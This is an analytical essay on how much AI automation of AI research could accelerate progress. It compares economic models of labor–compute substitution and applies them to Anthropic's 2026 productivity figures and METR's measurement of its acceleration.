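In the Jones equation, a single quantity A stands for both the efficiency and the capability of AI. Tadepalli's task-based model separates them. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The model assumes that tasks are complements and that the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed.

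For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to become both cheaper to run and able to do more tasks. If it only becomes cheaper, progress comes to depend on the people doing the remaining tasks. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more work. The single condition that r exceeds 1 therefore becomes two conditions, one for each kind of progress, and long-run acceleration depends on the lower of the two returns.

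Tadepalli's growth rates for efficiency and research labor imply efficiency returns of 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of all research tasks and which of them AI can do, so he uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

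The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research input raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research about 11-fold, which corresponds to capability returns of 3.45. A twofold rise would be enough.

| | Central value | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
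| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, because the data are too poor and come from past rather than current AI development.

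His result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, because the feedback could be too weak now and still become strong enough later. They ask whether it is strong enough today, when people still do much of the research, while he asks whether it would become strong enough if efficiency and capability kept responding to research as they have so far.

The capability result relies on the assumption that a longer horizon on METR's tasks means AI can do the same share of real research, which includes work that is harder to specify and check. The model also treats research taste beyond the human level as a gain in efficiency on one task, so it leaves out the possibility that choosing much better experiments could by itself cause an acceleration.

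Its largest omission is experiment compute. If experiments need chips and α is 0.55, the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.59, even if experiment compute has grown no faster than staff. Far fewer than 49% of the simulations would then show a lasting acceleration.

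## The same labor multiplier under different parameters

Forecasters disagree about α, σ and λ, and they rarely apply their values to the same amount of labor. Greenblatt's worked example multiplies labor by 4, while Davidson and Houlden multiply it by 900. Applying the same labor multipliers to each set of parameters shows which disagreements matter for today's AI and which matter only near full automation.

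### Four values of σ with compute fixed

For a serial multiplier and a fixed supply of experiment compute, the CES function gives

S = [(1−α) + α · U^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The next table keeps α at 0.55, the value in Greenblatt's Redwood Research post, and changes only σ. At a σ of 1, the formula is his fixed-power rule. A σ of 0.83 is the lower end of the range Davidson considers most likely in his Forethought note on compute bottlenecks. A σ of 0.67 is close to the estimate for US manufacturing, and at 0.5 the formula becomes Amdahl's law. All the values are calculated from the formula, not measured.

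| Labor multiplier (U) | S at σ = 1 | S at σ = 0.83 | S at σ = 0.67 | S at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.04 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 54 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

For example, at a labor multiplier of 4 and a σ of 0.67, ρ is −0.5, so S is (0.45 + 0.55/2)^(−2), or 1.90.

If AI doubles research labor, algorithms improve 38% faster at a σ of 0.5 and 46% faster at a σ of 1. At a labor multiplier of 30, S is three times as large under the fixed-power rule (σ = 1) as under Amdahl's law (σ = 0.5). Greenblatt trusts his rule up to about that multiplier, so σ can make a large difference even within the range where he applies it.

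An approximation for small multipliers shows why σ matters so little at first:

ln S ≈ α · ln U + ½ · ρ · α(1−α) · (ln U)²

The first term depends on α but not on σ, which enters the second term through ρ. When labor doubles and σ is 0.5, the terms are 0.38 and −0.06. When labor quadruples, the first term doubles to 0.76 and the second quadruples to −0.24. The effect of σ therefore grows faster than the effect of α as AI adds more labor.

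Lowering α in Greenblatt's rule to 0.3, the bottom of his range, reduces S from 1.46 to 1.23 at a labor multiplier of 2, while lowering σ to 0.5 instead reduces it only to 1.38. At a multiplier of 10, either change reduces S from 3.5 to 2.0. At 30, lowering σ reduces S more, to 2.1, compared with 2.8 for lowering α. For a forecaster worried about overestimating progress, α is therefore the bigger concern below a multiplier of about 10 and σ the bigger concern above it.

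### Why small multipliers do not reveal σ

Suppose a company knew that AI had doubled its research labor and that its algorithms were improving 1.4 times as fast as a result. A fixed-power function with an α of 0.485 and a CES function with an α of 0.55 and a σ of 0.57 would both fit this observation exactly. The two functions give very different predictions for later AI.

| Labor multiplier | S with α = 0.485, σ = 1 | S with α = 0.55, σ = 0.57 |
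|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 30 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2.9 |

Waiting until the labor multiplier reached 4 would help only slightly. The two values of S would then differ by 9%, and a 20% error in the company's estimate of the labor multiplier could account for the whole difference. The company can therefore infer little from today's modest speed-ups about what happens when AI does all the research, even if the evidence is accurate enough to give a good estimate of α.

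A company could learn more by asking how much another doubling of labor would add than by looking at the total speed-up, which includes early gains that are large whatever σ is. With α at 0.55, going from a labor multiplier of 4 to 8 raises S by 46% if σ is 1, by 38% if it is 0.83, and by 13% if it is 0.5. Measuring this gain could reveal strong complementarity fairly early. Distinguishing a σ of 0.83 from a σ of 1 would still be hard, even though S has a limit at 0.83 and not at 1.

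### What estimates from the wider economy imply

The range of 0.45 to 0.87 that critics of fast takeoff cite for σ seems to come from Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*. They combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies to get a long-run figure for the whole economy, and found that most industries didn't differ significantly from it. Across that range, with α at 0.55, the ceiling on S varies from 1.9 to about 210, while S at a labor multiplier of 4 varies from 1.6 to 2.1.

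Knoblach and colleagues also rejected the fixed-power form throughout their analysis. Because they were estimating the long-run value of σ, this counts somewhat against Davidson's argument that σ is close to 1 in the long run.

Even the range is in dispute. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which averaged 0.9. After they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems, the average fell to 0.3. In the formula, that correction would lower the ceiling from about 1,300 to 1.4. Because the ceiling is so sensitive to this input, the estimates give almost no guidance about AI research, even before allowing for the differences between factories and AI companies.

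The AI Futures Model gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 201 for the speed of research with unlimited coding labor, which is close to the economic range of 1.9 to 210 only by coincidence. The economic range is calculated from σ and an assumed α for all research labor, while the AI Futures interval is an input that the modelers chose by judgment. The AI Futures interval also covers only coding, and better research taste would multiply the ceiling. For example, giving every researcher the taste of someone at the 99.9th percentile would raise the central ceiling from 15 to about 51.

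The ceiling also stays fixed only if a company keeps doing the same kind of research. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland expects companies with vast amounts of AI labor to move towards research that needs less experiment compute, but the model leaves out this shift. In the CES formula, the shift would be a rise in α. With σ at 0.83, raising α from 0.55 to 0.7 increases the ceiling from 54 to about 410.

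Davidson and Houlden conclude in their Forethought paper that, averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast after full automation. With compute fixed, software would have to improve about six times as fast. Their automated researchers are worth a serial multiplier of 231. At an α of 0.55, this gives an initial S of 6 only if σ is at least about 0.74. The manufacturing estimate of 0.7 is slightly too low, although progress could still reach the required average by accelerating later.

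### The published models side by side

Forecasters also choose different values of α. At the high end, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, because labor accounts for about 70% of US spending on research and development. But that figure covers all research, and AI companies spend a much larger share of their research budgets on computing, so 0.7 is probably too high for them.

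At the low end, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives labor between 12% and 35% of the combined exponent on labor and compute. Kwa, who built the model, applies this to parallel labor, while Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 applies to serial labor, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If λ is 0.5, Greenblatt's exponent becomes 0.275 on parallel labor. Compute keeps its exponent of 0.45, so labor's share is 0.275/0.725, or 38%, slightly above Kwa's range. With the same λ, Kwa's range corresponds to a serial α of about 0.21 to 0.52, and a serial multiplier of 4 then gives an S between 1.3 and 2.1.

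The next table applies the main published parameters to the same serial multipliers. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ but not a usable α, so their rows use an assumed α of 0.55.

| Model | α | σ | S at U = 4 | S at U = 30 | S with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 0.55 | 2.58 | 2.5 | 13 | No limit |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.7 | 1 | 2.6 | 11 | No limit |
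| Greenblatt | 0.55 | 1 | 2.1 | 6.5 | No limit |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | No limit |
| Davidson's lower value of σ | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 32 |
| AI Futures Model, faster coding only | 0.34 | 0.87 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 15 |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In all the models except those in the last two rows, a fourfold labor multiplier makes algorithmic progress 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast. At a multiplier of 30, the results from these models differ by a factor of five.

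The last two rows deserve less weight. Whitfill and colleagues left labor out mainly to keep their model simple. The estimated σ of 0 for frontier experiments is imprecise enough to allow values up to about 0.7. At 0.7, S would be 1.9 for a labor multiplier of 4 and 3.6 for one of 30.

### Adding a penalty for parallel labor

If the labor multiplier is parallel, the formula needs U^λ in place of U. The next table sets λ at 0.5.

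| σ | S with staff ten times as fast | S with ten times as many staff | Ceiling in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.9 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 54 |
| 0.67 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The penalty makes σ even harder to detect, because with ten times as many staff, S varies only from 1.6 to 1.9 across the table. The ceiling doesn't change, because enough copies can still supply any amount of effective labor. But matching a serial multiplier of 30 would take 900 times as many researchers.

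This result depends on applying λ only to labor. Whitfill and Wu apply it to research effort as a whole, which lowers the ceiling too. With λ at 0.5, the ceiling falls from 54 to 7.4 when σ is 0.83, and from 2.2 to 1.5 when σ is 0.5. Their version makes more sense if extra researchers repeat each other's experiments, because that wastes chips as well as labor.

Even unlimited copies of an AI may not supply unlimited labor, because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. Tadepalli gives a limit of 5.9 on the labor multiplier from an AI that could do half of all research tasks. Treating that as parallel labor, with λ at 0.5 and α at 0.55, gives an S of no more than 1.6 even if σ is 1. For an AI that could do 90% of the tasks, S could reach about 5.

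Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 describes how easily one research task can replace another. Mistaking it for the elasticity between labor and experiment compute would give a ceiling of 3.5.

### When compute grows as well

All the ceilings so far assume that the company never gets more chips for experiments. If experiment compute grows by a factor k while AI multiplies labor by U, research effort rises by a factor of

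k · [(1−α) + α · (U/k)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

σ now matters only through U/k, the growth of labor relative to compute. If both grow equally, the bracket equals 1 and research effort rises by exactly U, whatever α and σ are. The limit disappears because extra workers always have extra chips to use.

The next table shows the rise in research effort when the labor multiplier is 30. These figures include the contribution of the new chips, so they aren't values of S.

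| Growth in experiment compute | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.67 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 3x | 11 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| 10x | 18 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| 30x | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In his July 2026 note for METR, Kwa gives a realistic example in which Anthropic's compute grows eightfold in two years while its researchers' labor multiplier reaches 3.52. Greenblatt's rule implies that research would then be 5.1 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI would account for a factor of 2 and the added compute for the rest. With σ at 0.5, research would be 4.7 times as fast, so the choice of σ would make little difference in this case.

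σ would affect how much of that gain is due to AI. If labor and compute are strong complements, a company with eight times the chips and no AI would be badly short of labor. Adding the AI would then make research 2.9 times as fast, compared with 1.6 times if compute had stayed fixed. Under the fixed-power rule, the gain from AI is 2 in both cases. So the same labor multiplier can become more valuable as a company buys chips, but only if σ is below 1.

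Kwa's timelines model uses a fixed-power function partly because he expects the ratio of effective labor to compute to change by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the forecast period. The ratio barely changes in simulations where AI automates 99% of AI research around 2034. His argument holds if labor and compute are only mild complements, as in the AI Futures Model. With that model's ρ of −0.155 and an α of 0.55, a tenfold change in the ratio reduces the gain from labor by 10% compared with the fixed-power rule, and a 100-fold change reduces it by a third. With σ at 0.5, the reductions would be 44% and 83%, which are too large to ignore.

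The ratio of coding labor to compute may change little before AI can do all of a company's coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median estimates imply that the coding multiplier will rise from 2 to 20, the level needed for an automated coder, in about 21 months. Coding labor would grow tenfold in that time, and compute would grow sevenfold if it triples every year, the rate Kwa gives. σ could therefore have little effect until then, but a large effect soon afterwards if AI labor grows much faster than the supply of chips.

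### Which parameters matter most

The next table varies one parameter at a time, starting from Greenblatt's rule with a serial multiplier and fixed compute. It ranks the parameters by how much S changes across each one's published range. The range for σ runs from the lowest value in Knoblach and colleagues to 1, the fixed-power value.

| Rank at U = 4 | Range of S | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
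| 1. α, from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.5 to 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 2. Parallel or serial labor, λ from 0.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 3. σ, from 0.45 to 1 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1.3 |

| Rank at U = 30 | Range of S | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. α, from 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.8 to 11 | 3.9 |
| 2. σ, from 0.45 to 1 | 1.9 to 6.5 | 3.4 |
| 3. Parallel or serial labor, λ from 0.4 to 1 | 2.1 to 6.5 | 3.1 |

α stays first at 30 partly because its range extends above Greenblatt's central value as well as below it, while σ can only lower S from his rule. The three parameters are nearly level by then, so a forecaster who is unsure about all of them can't say much about a thirtyfold multiplier. At a multiplier of 4, knowing α and whether the labor is serial or parallel would remove most of the uncertainty.

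If Whitfill and Wu's two estimates were used as the range for σ, σ would rank first in both tables. S would run from 1 to 2.5 at a multiplier of 4 and from 1 to 13 at a multiplier of 30. That ranking depends heavily on the estimate of 0, at which even a small increase in labor does not raise S. With unlimited labor, σ ranks first on either range because it determines whether S has a limit.

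## The conversion applied to Anthropic's figures for 2026

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic published two figures that forecasters have tried to convert into a rate of progress. Its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and they were merging eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2024. In November, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and forecasters can use the fixed-power rule in reverse to convert that estimate into a labor multiplier.

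### Staff reports of a fourfold gain

The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey in March 2026. Anthropic reported it in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public.

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guessed that the true serial multiplier was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and that well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. Under his rule, a multiplier of 1.55 makes algorithmic progress 1.27 times as fast and overall progress 1.18 times as fast. A multiplier of 4 makes overall progress 1.76 times as fast. He also complained that Anthropic hadn't published the survey question or how long people spent answering it.

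There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and gave its staff survey little weight, citing the small sample, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Unlike Anthropic's staff, those developers had little experience with AI, but their error shows how far people can misjudge their own speed.

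A randomized trial avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If the newer model sped up all research labor that much, algorithmic progress would be 1.38 times as fast as with the older one. But the pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result, and it compared two models with each other rather than with no AI.

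### From eight times the code to the speed of research

Kwa started from the code figure instead. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. To turn this into a labor multiplier, he divided researchers' work into coding and everything else, and combined the two in a fixed-power function. If coding took a share τ of researchers' time before AI, and code output has risen by a factor M while the rest of their work is no faster, then

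U = M^τ

Kwa set τ at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With M at 8, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. He then applied Greenblatt's exponent:

S = 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

The first step assumes that coding and other work are neither strong complements nor close substitutes. Kwa tested this with a CES function and found that the assumption hardly affects the result. If the two are complements, researchers move time away from coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times the code then requires a very large speed-up per hour of coding, which leaves much more time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers move time into coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour produces the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close to e², or 7.4.

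| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labor multiplier (U) | S at α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 | 1.85 |

This elasticity is separate from the σ between labor and experiment compute. Kwa thinks it is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that Anthropic's researchers have almost stopped coding.

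The share of time that researchers used to spend coding, τ, matters much more. If τ was 0.3, the labor multiplier is 1.9 and S is 1.4. If τ was 0.7, the multiplier is 4.3 and S is 2.2. Kwa says he is substantially uncertain about τ but keeps it at 0.5 for simplicity.

The larger objection is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2021–2024, because AI may speed up routine code more than the code that important experiments depend on. Kwa modeled this by assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, which lowered the labor multiplier to between 2.33 and 2.66.

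AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. They added roughly 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain most of the recent increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, although the newer models don't seem much more verbose.

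Some of the extra code has little value. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who use AI to make project diagrams and web interfaces that nobody would have written by hand. One colleague objected that if AI code is 1.5 times as long, and only about half of what remains after adjusting for length is worth much, the real increase is closer to a factor of 2.5 than 8. Another critic suspected that much of the new code goes into products such as Claude Code, which earn revenue but don't directly improve the next model.

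| Assumption | U | S at α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much equally useful code | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Smaller speed-up on high-stakes code | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| The same, with AI code 1.83 times as long | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| AI code 1.5 times as long, and half of the rest worthless | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Eight times the code, with other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5, which makes S about 1.7. The objections are strong enough to allow an estimate below 2, but even the most pessimistic row shows a sizeable gain. Internal data on how researchers divide their time and how much of the code they use would narrow the range more than any refinement of the model.

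Kwa's figure of about 3.5 for a doubling is lower than Greenblatt's 5.3 because it covers only algorithmic progress, while Greenblatt's also counts progress from larger training runs. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so 5.3 is the appropriate figure. In terms of overall progress, Kwa's 1.77 for algorithms becomes 1.51, which is consistent with the Mythos system card, which described the acceleration as well short of a doubling.

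### Anthropic's estimate of what a doubling would take

The system card also stated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift that Anthropic observed. If the observed uplift is 4, the company expected a doubling at about 40. Two calculations give the labor exponent this implies, depending on whether Anthropic allowed for training compute:

- If all progress speeds up, 40^α = 2 and α is 0.19.
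- If only the two thirds from algorithms speeds up, 40^α = 2.5 and α is 0.25.

Both are less than half of Greenblatt's 0.55. They are near the bottom of the range that AI companies' budgets allow, and would fit a company that spends about four times as much on experiment compute as on researchers.

Anthropic may instead have assumed that labor and compute are strong complements. If α is 0.55, σ must be about 0.47 to 0.55 for a labor multiplier of 40 to double the rate of overall progress. The two explanations give different estimates of current progress. A labor multiplier of 4 makes overall progress 1.27 times as fast if α is 0.25 and σ is 1, but about 1.5 times as fast if α and σ are both 0.55.

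Greenblatt was very skeptical that a serial multiplier of 40 would only double progress, and asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it. He allowed that the company might have meant only that progress would double once staff answered about 40 in the same kind of survey. In that case the statement doesn't determine α, because nobody knows how survey answers relate to serial labor. If the real multiplier was 1.55, Greenblatt's own guess, then ten times that is 15.5 and the implied exponent is 0.25 to 0.33, still well below 0.55.

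### METR's measurement of the pace of progress

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's progress from inside the company from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try them.

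Its main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year at the later rate equals about two years at the earlier rate.

That interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only errors in the models' scores. Other modeling choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

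After also considering other evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

METR subjectively estimated, without decisive evidence, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves about the answer. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in October, in which staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

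Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to share its main conclusions and indicate where redactions mattered.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR also read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, though Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

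### The labor multiplier that would explain the acceleration

The fixed-power rule can run backwards. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI by itself would have raised overall progress to 1.72 times its old pace. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, then

S = (1.72 − 1/3) / (2/3) ≈ 2.08

and, with experiment compute unaffected by the AI help,

U = S^(1/α)

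With α at 0.55, U is about 3.8. The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the pace and for Greenblatt's other two exponents.

| Pace of progress since October 2025 | S from the AI-attributed part | U at α = 0.3 | U at α = 0.55 | U at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.12 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.48 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
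| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 1.60 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.08 | 11 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 3.16 | 46 | 8.1 | 5.2 |

The match between the 3.8 and the 4 in Anthropic's survey is weak evidence for either figure, because the survey took place about seven months before METR finished its work, and Anthropic's models improved a great deal in between. One could just as reasonably use the 12 from the October polls and conclude that α is 0.29.

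The calculation counts against Anthropic's April statement. With an exponent of 0.19 to 0.25, the same acceleration would require a labor multiplier of 18 or 19, far more than the code figures suggest and more than staff claimed even in the Slack polls. Either Anthropic underestimated how much a given amount of labor speeds up progress, or METR overestimated how much of the acceleration is due to AI labor.

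If algorithms account for only 0.41 of progress, as in the calculation from 3x yearly growth in efficiency, U rises from 3.8 to 6.3 at the same α. U also depends on the order in which one counts the causes. If other factors had already raised the pace to 1.18 before AI's contribution, AI help would have increased progress from algorithms from 0.85 to 1.57, so S would be 1.85 and U about 3.1.

METR also compared two periods, while S compares progress with and without AI at a single moment. The two comparisons agree only if growth in staff and chips would have kept the pace of progress steady without AI. Researchers already had some AI help before October 2025, so U here is the increase since then, which is smaller than the full labor multiplier.

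### Why a capability index is an imperfect measure

AECI scores depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so converting points into algorithmic efficiency requires knowing how much compute went into each model. It also requires assuming that every doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points.

Mythos Preview is the hardest case because some commentators think it was a much larger model than its predecessors. If so, part of the rise in scores could be a single jump from a bigger training run, even if algorithms improved no faster afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's data on unreleased models rule out a jump as the only explanation, because later models kept improving quickly. Including these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

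There could be both a jump and a steeper trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that scores rose 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before it, or 1.69 times if the faster trend began ten weeks later. With METR's 80%, a pace of 1.63 implies a labor multiplier of about 2.8 at α = 0.55, the same as Kwa's basic estimate. But the new fits use few models with large errors, and dprkay still thought the current pace was probably about double the old one.

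The faster trend may also have a cause largely unrelated to AI help. In a comment after METR's assessment, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Their scores began to rise about twice as fast, although coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's break came about a year later and could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

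This is a serious alternative to METR's 80%. METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, yet its main estimate fits one faster rate to the whole period since October. If AI caused little of the acceleration at first and most of it a year later, the other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, since the easy gains from a new training method can run out within a year, but it would be a coincidence. The growth in code and the interviews are independent evidence that AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but they don't show that this help explains four fifths of the change in the index.

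The index also covers mainly tasks whose answers are easy to check. A company can train directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do open-ended work. Benchmark developers also respond to models' progress, which could by itself keep the trend artificially straight.

### How much of the gain came from research compute

Tadepalli accepts METR's measurement but thinks METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration. In his post on Anthropic's acceleration, he argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Some of the acceleration would then come from the added computing power.

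The argument follows from Greenblatt's rule. One more unit of experiment compute adds research effort in proportion to

(U·L / K)^0.55

If AI doubles labor, each extra chip becomes 1.46 times as valuable for research. A company that can buy compute at a constant price, and places the same value on each unit of research effort, will keep buying until its research compute has doubled too. Because both have doubled, 55% of the gain in research effort comes from labor and 45% from compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli assigns 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI and 36 to research compute, with the other 20% of the acceleration unexplained.

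If compute rises in step with labor, research effort rises by the full factor U, whatever the values of α and σ. This greatly lowers the labor multiplier needed, so a U of about 2.1 is enough to explain a speed-up of 2.08. AI's own contribution, S, still depends on α.

| α | U if AI labor alone caused the gain | U if compute rose in step | AI's own contribution (S) in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
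| 0.3 | 11 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.55 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

A multiplier of 2.1 fits the code data. It is at the top of Kwa's range after he allows for verbose code, so this explanation of METR's result doesn't require taking either the survey or the full eightfold increase in code at face value.

METR's findings don't contradict the argument, because METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from the compute used to test ideas. The interviews also suggest that researchers ran more experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. Another said that ideas and compute now held them back, but code no longer did.

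The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. A company that wants to run more experiments has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. If each doubling of research compute made the next unit 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic would have expanded its research compute much less. AI would then account for 80% of the combined gain from labor and compute, and the labor multiplier needed would be about 2.9. Tadepalli acknowledges that the price probably does rise, but thinks it would have to rise this steeply for METR's figure to hold. Complementarity between labor and compute would support his position, since with σ at 0.5, the same price increase reduces AI's share of the gain to about 73% for small changes.

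Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to its researchers. AI would account for 80% of the combined gain only if the increase in compute were less than a third of the optimal increase, measured in logarithms. Tadepalli finds that implausible a year into the acceleration, because dividing up compute is among the most important decisions an AI company makes. He also rejects a labor exponent far above 0.55, since AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute.

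All of this shows what a company would have reason to do, but there is little direct evidence that Anthropic did it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic was clearly able to expand, but that total includes the compute used to serve customers, and rapid growth in compute was already part of the earlier pace. Tadepalli's explanation requires research compute to have risen above its old trend, to about 2.1 times the trend level if it kept up with labor. At growth of 4x a year, that is about six months ahead of trend.

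Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its research compute for each quarter since early 2025. The company has begun to report its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but a single snapshot can't test the argument.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. METR may have credited AI with the gain from added compute because Anthropic would have had less use for that compute without AI. This is a reasonable way to estimate AI's total effect, but it overstates S, which holds compute fixed. It would also mislead a regulator deciding whether to limit research compute. If chips supply nearly half of the gain, such a limit would slow progress considerably more than METR's attribution suggests.

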